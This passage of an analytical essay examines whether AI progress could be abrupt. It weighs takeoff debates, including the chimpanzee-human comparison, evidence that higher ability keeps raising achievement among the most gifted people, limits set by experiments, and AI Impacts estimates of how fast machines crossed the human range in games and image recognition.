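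The case for a collective gain is still strong, since nobody could invent a nuclear reactor alone, starting from nothing. Robin Hanson extended this point to machines in his debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, meaning the many facts and methods it has accumulated, and much less from its overall design. An AI project with a slightly better design would still have to build up or buy most of its content, so it could not easily race ahead of the rest of the world.

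Language models complicate Hanson's view because they quickly acquire a great deal of content from text that people have already written. In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects more gradual progress, Yudkowsky treats GPT-3's breadth as refuting Hanson's expectation that AI would advance one specialised field at a time. But much of that breadth came from the quantity of text GPT-3 learned from, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. GPT-3 is stronger evidence against his view that content is slow to acquire.

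### How much sharing is left to gain

Even if communication is a single threshold, humans may be only 1 percent of the way past it. They pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, through speech, writing and years of practice. An AI could copy itself and transfer complete skills, which Yudkowsky likens to having thousands of telepathic Einsteins.

A defender of the one-time gain can answer that the first 1 percent may be worth more than all the rest. Yudkowsky imagines a constant population of 100 million in which achievement depends on the largest body of thinking that anyone can draw on. He leaves the details open, but a simple formula gives the result he describes. If each of N people does one lifetime of thinking and can use a share s of everyone else's, each person can draw on

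1 + s(N − 1)

lifetimes of thinking.

| People | Share of others' thinking that each can use | Lifetimes of thinking available to each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | 99 million |

In a population of 100 million, going from no sharing to 1 percent multiplies the available thinking by a million, while going from 1 to 99 percent multiplies it by only 99. A thousand people who share 1 percent of their thinking do better than 100 million who share nothing, but even a thousand who share everything do worse than 100 million who share 1 percent.

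Whether the later increase is worth less depends on how quickly problems get harder. If each discovery takes ten times as much thinking as the last, a millionfold increase yields about six more discoveries and a 99-fold increase yields about two. But if every discovery takes the same amount of thinking, the later increase is worth about 98 times as much as the first, because it adds 98 million lifetimes instead of one million.

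The formula also leaves out losses that build up from one step to the next. Yudkowsky objects that any noise or inefficiency would make the conclusion less clear, and that the formula would not describe a nuclear pile with impurities that absorb neutrons. Suppose each idea would lead to 1.1 further ideas on average, but people lose a fifth of them through poor communication. Each idea then leads to 0.88 others, and the chain dies out. If people lose only a twentieth, each idea leads to 1.045 others, and the number of ideas keeps growing. A moderate improvement in sharing can therefore have a very large effect long after people began sharing ideas.

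Copying errors matter for a similar reason. The post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully learners copy a skill. Raising the chance of a correct copy from 90 to 95 percent doubles the expected length of the chain along which the skill survives, from about 10 people to 20. At 99 percent the chain reaches about 100 people, and at 99.99 percent about 10,000. An extra percentage point therefore lengthens the chain most near 100 percent and hardly at all near zero. Humans can partly make up for poor copying by comparing several teachers or consulting a book. An engineer can avoid the problem by copying a trained neural network exactly, although it is harder to combine what two networks have learned separately.

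The model's starting point of no sharing at all may not describe chimpanzees either, since some of their habits seem to pass from one animal to another. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes a complaint by the primatologist Christophe Boesch that researchers apply a double standard, requiring proof that such habits are learned by imitation or teaching in apes but not in humans. If chimpanzees share a little, group size matters. In a group of 50, sharing 1 percent gives each animal only about 1.5 lifetimes of thinking to draw on, compared with a million at the same rate in a population of 100 million. Much of the human gain would then come from connecting more and more people rather than from crossing a threshold, and adding machines could continue it if they did not all have the same ideas.

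Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press and the industrial revolution that followed seem to have brought larger returns than speech or writing, if the important step was being able to communicate at all. The formula allows for this if early sharing was very limited, since going from 0.1 to 1 percent still multiplies the available thinking by about ten. But the first steam-powered factories came roughly three centuries after Gutenberg's press, and population, trade and scientific method all changed in between. The example is good evidence that writing left more to gain from sharing knowledge, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much remains.

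### Whether some ideas are out of reach

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger version of the claim about abstraction in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could. On this view, an AI might think faster or remember more than a person, but people could understand every kind of idea that it could. Yudkowsky discusses a similar premise in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*. Its characters accept a "General Intelligence Theorem", and although human-level minds run on fast computers, there are no superintelligences.

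The idea resembles a well-established result about computers. A universal computer can imitate any other computer by following a description of it, and even simple systems can be universal. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours, can run any program if it has enough space and time. A new laptop is faster than an old one, but the old one could compute anything the new one can if it had enough memory. The laws of physics appear to be computable, so a universal computer could in principle simulate a brain. If human minds are universal in the same way, no other mind differs from them in kind.

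Yudkowsky finds the argument from universality much weaker than the argument from communication. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. One of them, if she were immortal and never bored, could simulate von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, following a rule for each mark without knowing what the marks meant. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but she still wouldn't, because nothing in her own brain would represent it. An immortal mouse would be universal in this sense too, so universality cannot explain why humans achieve more than mice.

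The method would also be very slow. If she updated one neuron per second without sleeping, updating every one of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain once would take about 2,700 years, and a moment's thought would need many such rounds.

Deutsch could reply that he means real understanding, which people can reach in any subject given enough time, memory and interest. Even if he is right, we can infer little from this about the returns to intelligence. If one mind needs an afternoon to reach an idea and another needs a million years, the slower mind can reach it only in principle. A machine that differed from people only in speed and memory could still do far more intellectual work than they do, and so count as a superintelligence.

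Yudkowsky thinks that if there is a real threshold of generality, humans are below it. A mind above it could quickly find a good way to represent almost any solvable problem, perhaps by rewriting its own code. He therefore says humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees and avoids calling human intelligence general without qualification.

A better argument for a ceiling would be that human powers of abstraction might be enough to understand every technology worth having, in which case greater powers would achieve little. Yudkowsky concedes that all the future technologies people can imagine seem to be within human understanding, but he doesn't consider this strong evidence. People would find it hard to imagine a technology whose principles were beyond them, so they would imagine much the same technologies whether or not incomprehensible ones were possible.

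### Steps from zero to one

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) rejects the view of many writers on AI that it will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. He identifies two "zero-to-one" differences between humans and chimpanzees, which are symbolic language and technology that improves over generations. Humans went from having no physics to predicting the motion of the planets very accurately, and further research can only make those predictions slightly better. They also went from using only the energy they digested to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. They can harvest more, but he regards that as a difference of quantity.

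Vinding also points out that these changes happened mostly between early humans and people today. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics, but nobody could teach it to them. Since knowledge and technology grew through exchanges among many brains, he doubts that improving a single machine would bring a comparable leap. He also thinks it unlikely that one AI system's abilities will suddenly increase on their own.

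Whether a change goes from zero to one depends partly on how we describe it. Powered flight was a step from none to some, but also an increase in the speed of travel. Yudkowsky observes that in a sense every gain is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet people have kept making new gains. He accepts that humans may have crossed real thresholds but strongly doubts that none remain. People cannot expand their minds onto new hardware, rewrite their own code, or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. A machine that could do these things would take steps from zero to one that no human has taken. Differences in quantity can also be decisive, as when nuclear weapons replaced conventional explosives.

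The late arrival of science and technology can also support the opposite conclusion. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky argues that a brain that evolved for chipping flint axes and outwitting other humans was able to build nuclear power plants. Building them required new knowledge but no redesign of the brain. The effects of a small improvement in a brain may therefore stay hidden until the right knowledge is available. AI developers already have that knowledge in writing, so a similar improvement in a machine might have visible effects much sooner.

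Vinding also disputes the belief that superintelligent machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to animals. He quotes Hanson, who thinks that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas human sciences of the mind apply to many possible minds. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that people can already calculate some of the limits on a computer built around a star, such as the delay the speed of light would impose on its messages to other stars. These are good reasons to think that humans could understand a superintelligence in general terms. But it might still outperform them, just as a chess program can beat a player every time even if the player understands how it works.

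### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans became powerful very suddenly by evolutionary standards, but denies that AI is likely to do the same. He made the argument in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds", which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as returning to some of Hanson's earlier ideas and adding new ones. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his four-part argument at length.

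1. Natural selection made chimpanzees good at living as chimpanzees, which depends very little on inventing things, doing science or accumulating knowledge.
2. Selection has no foresight, so it cannot favour a skill because distant descendants will benefit. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when the group gains a lot.
3. A quality that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. A carmaker that cares only about top speed may raise it a little every year, while the noise inside the car jumps up and down from one model to the next.
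4. AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should increase fairly smoothly.

If he is right, a chimpanzee's brain needs only small changes to be useful for technology, but natural selection did not favor those changes. Developers would make such changes early, so general ability would first appear in systems that were otherwise quite weak.

Christiano adds that the plausibility of this story limits how much anyone should learn from the human case. Suppose a sudden rise was certain if intelligence naturally comes in jumps, but still had a 50 percent chance if progress is naturally smooth, because evolution was selecting for something else. Observing the rise would then only double the odds in favour of jumps. Yudkowsky replies that stories which explain away the few contradictory cases often deserve a low probability. If the chance of a sudden rise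 under smooth progress was 5 percent, the same observation would multiply the odds by 20.

Yudkowsky also argues that we can learn something about intelligence from the human case, whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution adds a few genes at a time. If a few additions to an ape's brain opened up so many new fields at once, there must be designs in which a small change brings a very wide range of abilities. AI researchers could come across one of them. He thinks Christiano is probably right that general ability will appear first in otherwise weak systems, but adds that developers might then run such a system with a hundred times as much computing power, which engineers cannot do with an ape's brain.

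Both sides therefore accept that a small change could have a powerful effect, but they disagree about whether developers would overlook it for long. One reader's comment on the post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* supports the possibility of such a change by asking how else humans could have evolved. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only a 30 percent chance that researchers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. It notes that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of the detailed design of a modern system to an automatic training process that they do not understand well, and they may not know how to train for the abilities they want. But pursuing every such improvement is a very demanding standard. Progress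 could be fairly smooth even if researchers missed some, especially since people can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot.

The post also considers why no other species has developed advanced culture, and gives three explanations with probabilities it calls very rough. The explanation closest to Christiano's, at 45 percent, is that selection did not directly favour cultural skills, because a language is useless without listeners, speakers may lie, and listeners may not return the favour. However, chimpanzees and other animals do help one another, often starting with relatives, so culture could have begun the same way. The post gives 40 percent to the possibility that cultural skills are of little use until other abilities are good enough, and 15 percent to the possibility that they are too complex for animals without those abilities. In either of the last two cases, AI might also improve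 suddenly once the other abilities were in place, even if developers had been aiming at cultural skills from the start.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* rejects the comparison for a different reason. For most of evolutionary history, what each animal learned died with it. Only its genes carried over, and they changed very slowly. Progress was therefore bound to accelerate sharply once each generation could build on what the previous one had learned. Developers do not train AI by repeatedly deleting everything it has learned and slightly changing its initial design, so they should not expect the same acceleration. This is a strong objection to treating human evolution as a model of AI training, but it is weaker when applied to what happens after training. If thousands of copies of a system each learn something on the job and then lose it, a good method of keeping and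 combining those lessons could bring a sudden gain.

Even if Christiano is right that AI progress will be gradual, it could still be extremely fast. By gradual, he means that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while at 3 percent a year doubling takes about 23 years. An economy that reached 19 percent growth and then doubled in a single year would be changing faster than any in history. His argument is about the path of AI progress, not how far it could go, so machines that improved without a sudden jump could still end up as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

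## What higher ability achieves among people

The comparison with chimpanzees does not show how much one person gains by being cleverer than another. Psychologists and economists have studied this by testing large numbers of young people and looking up their achievements decades later. Many people believe that extra ability stops mattering beyond an IQ of about 120. If so, a machine somewhat more able than the best people might achieve hardly more than they do.

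### Achievement within the top 1 percent

An ordinary school test cannot rank the most able children, because many of them answer every question correctly. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, therefore gives children of 12 or 13 the SAT, a college entrance exam. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that even exceptional children can score differently from one another on an exam written for much older students. The study follows over 5,000 people in five groups, four of which took the SAT as children, while the fifth consists of graduate students in science and engineering.

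In a study of people in the top 1 percent of ability, 13.2 percent of the highest-scoring quarter held a patent as adults, compared with 4.8 percent of the lowest-scoring quarter. The highest quarter were also about twice as likely to have incomes above the 95th percentile (10.5 percent compared with 4.8 percent).

On a bell curve, the top 1 percent begins at an IQ of about 135. The lowest quarter of that group would average about 136 and the highest quarter about 147, a gap of 0.7 standard deviations. That gap would go with nearly three times the chance of a patent. The real gap was probably wider, because one of the groups studied consists of children chosen for being in the top 1 in 10,000. If the gap was between 0.7 and 1.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation went with two to four times the chance of a patent.

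*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports on 1,586 participants, whom researchers followed for more than 25 years. Among participants whose highest degree was at the same level, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with their childhood score in mathematics. More able people's advantage therefore doesn't come only from earning higher degrees. Getting into better universities might still explain some of it, because two doctorates can differ greatly in quality.

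Vanderbilt University (2014) reports that by age 38, 44 percent of the 1 in 10,000 group had a doctorate, counting degrees in medicine and law, and that the group had published 392 refereed articles in science and technology. Duke University's talent search found 259 equally gifted children, and 37 percent of them had doctorates by age 40. But only 9 percent held patents, a smaller share than in the top quarter of the larger study, although the Duke group was more select. The ratios evidently depend on the programme and the generation, so the estimate of two to four times is rough.

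Much besides ability also matters among such people. In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) reject the idea of a threshold but find that interests and preferred ways of living affect who chooses a scientific career, performs well in it and stays.

### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, teams of up to six gifted school students from each country attempt the same six hard problems, worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 through databases of doctorates, publications and citations.

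Each additional point was associated with 2.6 percent more publications in mathematics and 4.5 percent more citations. In 2000, a contestant needed 11 points for a bronze medal and 30 for a gold. Over that 19-point difference, the estimates compound to about 1.6 times as many publications and 2.3 times as many citations. About 22 percent of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and the chance of earning one rose by one percentage point with each additional point scored.

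The advantage showed no sign of disappearing at the top. Even among gold medallists, those with more points were more likely to earn a doctorate and to earn it at a leading university, and they had more publications and citations. Scores on the harder problems predicted later success better than scores on the easier ones.

Among the 1,023 contestants who went on to a doctorate in mathematics, each additional point was still associated with about 2 percent more publications and 4 percent more citations. This is notable because low scorers who became mathematicians probably had some other strength, such as unusual persistence, that should have narrowed the gap. The relation was somewhat weaker but still present when Agarwal and Gaulé compared only people who had competed in the same year and attended the same graduate school.

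A high score might also lead to success because the medal it earns brings opportunities. Agarwal and Gaulé tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cutoffs. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver, although contestants with those scores had almost the same ability. The estimated effects of crossing a cutoff on later success were close to zero, though imprecise. The comparison does not rule out subtler advantages, such as better early training that improved both the score and the later career. Agarwal and Gaulé use "talent" to mean problem-solving ability in the teenage years, whether it came from birth or from practice.

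The results for the very highest achievements are more striking but less certain. An olympiad gold medallist who earned a doctorate was about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as a typical doctoral graduate of a top-ten programme. But only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won one, so a few different decisions by the prize committee would change that figure considerably. Former olympiad medallists won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018.

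Olympiad scores account for only about 8 percent of the variation in publications and citations. A relation can be steep on average and still leave most of the variation unexplained. The higher scorer of two contestants is more likely to publish more, but very often the lower scorer does.

### Whether the benefits level off

Studies of the whole population have found similar results. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, combined four long-running American and British studies with 48,558 participants. For each outcome in education, work, health and social life, they tested whether a curve fitted the relation with ability better than a straight line. Ability explained between almost none and about a quarter of the variation, depending on the outcome. Allowing for a curve explained only another 0.1 percent of the variation on average, and they found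 no level beyond which more ability stopped helping.

This is good evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120, since nearly one person in ten scores higher than that. It is weaker evidence about genius, because a representative sample of this size contains fewer than 500 people from the top 1 percent and about five from the top 1 in 10,000.

Earnings in Sweden seem to contradict all of this. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the military test scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that extreme career success is more likely to come from "family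 resources or luck" than from ability.

The result may be specific to Sweden. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö repeated the analysis with similar Finnish data and found that average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged about the 68th percentile on the test, and the top 1 percent of earners averaged the 80th. Terviö later joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg in a study of over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, which also found that ability rose most steeply at the top. According to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 percent of earners score about one standard deviation above men with median earnings.

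The countries differ less than these descriptions suggest. In all three, the highest earners score on average roughly one standard deviation above ordinary men. The difference is in how average scores change with income within the top tenth of earners. Terviö could not explain this difference, but he suggests that wealthy Swedes may take more of their income as capital gains, which a study of wages would miss, or that some future top earners in Sweden made little effort on the test.

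Even if the Swedish plateau is real, extra ability could still bring a large advantage. Keuschnigg and colleagues compare the ability of people at different earnings levels, whereas the question here is how someone's prospects change as ability rises. Suppose 500 of 1,000 high scorers and 100 of 1,000 low scorers enter a well-paid profession, and a tenth of its members then become rich by chance. The rich are no more able on average than their colleagues, since five sixths of each group are high scorers. Yet 5 percent of all high scorers become rich, compared with 1 percent of all low scorers.

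The military tests also measure ability too coarsely at the top of the range. They sort men into nine bands, each half a standard deviation wide except at the extremes, and the highest band includes everyone above an IQ of about 126. The entire top 1 percent falls into that band, so the Swedish wage data cannot show whether men with an IQ of 150 earn more than men with an IQ of 135.

Wages are also a poor measure of what a person contributes. A gifted mathematician may choose to work at a university rather than a bank, and a theorem earns its discoverer almost nothing. Achievements that depend more directly on solving problems are more clearly linked to ability. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median.

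### Why output is more unequal than test scores

William Shockley shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he counted the papers and patents of scientists at several laboratories. Some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run or speak, so he looked for a way in which ordinary differences between people could produce such unequal output.

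*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post on the ecology blog Dynamic Ecology, describes the explanation he proposed. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist in making changes. Failure at any one of these prevents publication. The rate of publication is therefore proportional to the product of eight factors:

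output = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50 percent better than average at all eight produces 1.5⁸ (about 26) times as much as an average scientist. Someone who is better at only some of them has a much smaller advantage.

| Factors that are 50 percent higher | Output compared with average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 7.6 times |
| 8 | 25.6 times |

The effect of intelligence on output therefore depends heavily on how many factors it improves. It plausibly helps with finding a problem, solving it, recognising a result, knowing when to stop and writing. It probably does less for the determination to submit a paper again after two journals have rejected it. A 15 percent advantage in each of five of the eight factors would double output, and the same advantage in all eight would triple it. Such modest improvements could produce differences like those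 between the most and least able quarters in the American study.

A single weakness can also cancel many strengths. A scientist who is 50 percent better than average at seven of the tasks but has only a tenth of the average success at the eighth will produce 1.7 times as much as an average colleague. *Leaky Pipelines*, an online essay on processes of this kind, points out that when several stages improve, the remaining ones become severe bottlenecks. A machine that was brilliant at solving problems but poor at choosing them would be limited in this way. Collaboration reduces the problem, as one reader of the blog post remarks, because a colleague can supply the missing skill.

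The model also has a ceiling if each factor is the chance of clearing a hurdle, because a chance can't exceed 1. Suppose an average scientist clears each hurdle two times in three. Someone 50 percent better at each hurdle never fails, so the most anyone could achieve per attempt is 26 times the average. If the average scientist clears each hurdle only one time in three, the maximum is more than 6,000 times the average. How much room there is above the best people therefore depends on how often they still fail, which publication counts don't measure. The ceiling doesn't apply to gains from making more attempts or choosing more important problems.

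Another reader calculated that if the eight skills were independent, only one scientist in 256 would be above average at all of them. If a common factor like *g* underlies the skills, there are more such scientists and output is more unequal, because the same people have the advantage at every stage.

Nobody has measured the eight factors separately, and other processes can produce equally lopsided results. Early success brings grants, students and attention, which make further success easier, a process sociologists call the Matthew effect. 80,000 Hours (2021), a careers organisation, gives the example of novelists, who can sell any number of copies of a book without further work and whose existing fans help sell the next one. It adds that citations could be extremely unequal even if scientific ability is not, because researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite. Joo, Aguinis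 and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, link different shapes of inequality to different processes, but Shockley's multiplied skills and repeated percentage gains from early success can both produce the same kind of curve.

Pay varies far less than output. According to the blog post, Shockley noticed that the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100 percent more than the average one while producing ten times as much. A study that measured the value of ability by salary would therefore miss most of the difference in output.

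### Gains in a contest and gains in knowledge

A talented person's success does not necessarily add much to what humanity knows. Suppose two mathematicians are working on the same theorem, and the slightly more able one would prove it in ten months and the other in eleven. The faster one gets the publication, the citations and perhaps a professorship, even though the world gets the theorem only one month earlier than it otherwise would have.

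Prizes exaggerate returns for the same reason. A committee awards at most four Fields Medals every four years. If every mathematician became twice as capable, they would produce far more mathematics, but the number of medals would stay the same. The olympiad results for citations have this problem to a lesser degree, since a paper may attract citations that would otherwise have gone to a rival's.

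High pay can also come from capturing a larger share of existing wealth. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that wages in Swedish finance rose sharply although workers' measured talent did not improve. They concluded that finance workers were receiving growing rents, meaning pay above what it would take to attract them. Treating those wages as a return to ability would overstate what ability produces.

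On the other hand, a contest winner's contribution can be much larger than the reward. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman, who had a perfect score at the 1982 olympiad, proved the Poincaré conjecture after mathematicians had tried and failed for about a century. Agarwal and Gaulé quote a Yale mathematician, Bruce Kleiner, who thought the proof might otherwise have come a hundred years later or never. Perelman turned down both the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize, so a study of incomes would record no return.

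The effect of intelligence on research as a whole depends on how much sooner discoveries arrive. Agarwal and Gaulé estimate that if contestants from poorer countries had been as productive as those from richer ones, the whole group would have produced 10 percent more publications and received 17 percent more citations. These figures come closer to measuring a gain in knowledge than one person's prizes do, but reading them this way assumes that the additional papers would not just have anticipated results that others were about to publish.

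### Experiments, time and permission

Someone who discovers a promising drug needs a laboratory, trial volunteers, years of safety testing, and permission to sell it. Economists call such inputs complements because each is worth more when the others are available. When the other inputs are scarce, more intelligence may add little.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists ask about the marginal returns to labour or land. He lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical processes, missing data and rules that people make. He still expects AI to bring rapid progress, because intelligence can be used to get around many of these limits over time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology*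 (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations have to learn new ways of working and people will want evidence of safety before they rely on AI where mistakes are dangerous.

The time needed for trials can strongly limit how much faster thinking speeds up a project. If a project takes four years of thinking and six years of trials, a mind that did all the thinking instantly would finish in six years instead of ten, which is only 1.7 times as fast.

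The olympiad contestants show the same effect among people. At the same score, contestants from low-income countries later published 35 percent less than those from high-income countries and received 57 percent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, which is about the effect of scoring 15 fewer points. The whole difference was in doctorates earned in the contestant's own country, and weak mathematics departments there explain part of it. Among contestants who earned a doctorate, the remaining differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The loss was greatest for those with the highest scores, as would be expected if ability and opportunity multiply each other.

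Fields differ widely in how much they depend on things other than thought. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect abundant AI labour to accelerate mathematics, computer science and computational biology most, because much of the research can be done through reasoning and simulation. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. They also mention official timetables, which greater intelligence in the laboratory would not shorten. American rules require 15 days' notice of a meeting to consider a new vaccine, and the meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

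Mathematics is therefore the hardest field to reconcile with the view that the complements to intelligence always limit progress more than intelligence does. A mathematician needs training, time and earlier results, but does not have to wait for cells to grow or for a regulator to approve a proof. Even among gold medallists in mathematics, higher scorers still have an advantage. This doesn't show that the same would hold in medicine, but it makes it unlikely that human intelligence has already reached the point where more of it would be useless in every field.

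Even when experiments are necessary, a more able researcher may need fewer of them. Suppose one of 1,000 joints in a sealed pipe is blocked, and each test shows whether the blockage is to the left or right of a chosen point. Testing the joints in order takes about 500 tests on average, while always testing the middle of the remaining stretch takes at most ten. If each test takes a day, the second method saves more than a year on average.

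The same example shows the limit of such savings. Each test has only two possible results, so ten tests can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, and nine only 512. A superintelligence would also need about ten tests, unless it could deduce something about the blockage beforehand or design a test with more possible results. Planning that halved the number of trials would shorten the ten-year project to three years if the thinking took no time. To shorten it much further, a mind would have to replace trials with theory or simulation. Whether it could do so depends on how predictable the subject is. AI research faces the same constraint because its experiments need computing power.

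### How far the human evidence reaches

The best samples extend to people at about the one-in-10,000 level of ability, an IQ of roughly 156. Up to that level, people with higher ability achieve more on average, and in science and mathematics the gain per standard deviation is large. There is no good evidence that this gain shrinks as ability rises. Part of it probably comes from motivation and schooling that go with high scores, but the finding is enough to reject the belief that ability stops mattering at an IQ of 120.

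The measures used make it hard to extend the trend much further. In the top quarter of the American study, 13.2 percent of people held a patent. If that share doubled with each further standard deviation, everyone would hold one about three standard deviations higher, and the share could not rise further even if people became more inventive. Olympiad scores stop at 42. At 4.5 percent per point, another 100 points would bring 82 times as many citations, but no one can score that high, so there are no careers against which to check the estimate.

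People also differ from one another in only some of the ways that a machine could differ from them. Every scientist in these studies had one body, a career of perhaps forty years and about the same number of waking hours. In Shockley's model, the most productive people succeed more often at each step, and they make roughly as many attempts as a human life allows. If a machine could make a thousand attempts in the time a person needs for one, comparisons among people couldn't show how much it would gain, because the number of attempts people can make in a given time hardly varies.

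## How quickly machines cross the human range

Mental tests only rank people against each other, so measuring the width of the human range requires an outside standard, such as how long machines take to cross it. If the range is narrow, little time may pass between the first machine that matches an average person and the first that outperforms everyone.

### Two pictures of the scale

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws two scales of intelligence. The first, which he considers the everyday view, runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. The two humans are close together because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky thinks they differ at most by minor genetic adjustments.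 A machine that moved along this second scale at a steady pace would take a long time to reach the village idiot and would then pass Einstein almost at once.

When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second line in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. *The range of human intelligence*, from Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts, similarly describes the human range as large compared with the space below it. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Human bodies are also nearly identical in design, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

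No neutral scale can settle how wide the human range of intelligence is, because the answer changes with the unit. By brain weight, the human range is wider than the gap below it, since the smallest and largest human brains differ by about 800 grams, while the smallest is probably only about 500 grams heavier than a chimpanzee's. A list of brain parts makes all humans look alike, but it also makes them look similar to mice, which have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. Exam scores vary widely among people but can't be used to compare people with mice.

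AI Impacts prefers to ask how hard it is to build a machine that performs at each level. The time machines take to go from matching a weak or average performer to beating the best one is a rough measure of that difficulty.

### Crossing times in games and image recognition

AI Impacts has published estimates for several tasks.

| Task | Weak human level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
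| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional only) | About 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best measure of skill, the Elo rating, which predicts results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent. A beginner has a rating of about 800 and an average player 1,500, and the highest human rating so far is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program played at about 800, though the evidence for that figure is poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts therefore dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the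 program Rybka reached 2,902.

The other end points are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts from a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. It ends with a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew because of cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), which covers a strategy video game, takes its starting date from private conversations with programmers. The program AlphaStar beat a leading professional in 2018, but he ranked only about thirteenth that year, and the comparison also depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands.

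Machines can cross the human range at a very uneven pace. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs were better than beginners by 1987 and that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In September 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional without a handicap. Going from below professional level to the top therefore took less than two of the thirty years.

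Programs crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19 percent for five untrained people who tried the task. A program achieved 15.3 percent in 2012, and another achieved 4.5 percent in 2015, slightly better than the 5.1 percent of a person who had practised on several hundred images. But that person was the better of only two, and nobody trains for years to name objects in photographs as grandmasters train for chess. The lowest error rate a person could reach may therefore be below 5.1 percent, and the crossing may have taken longer.

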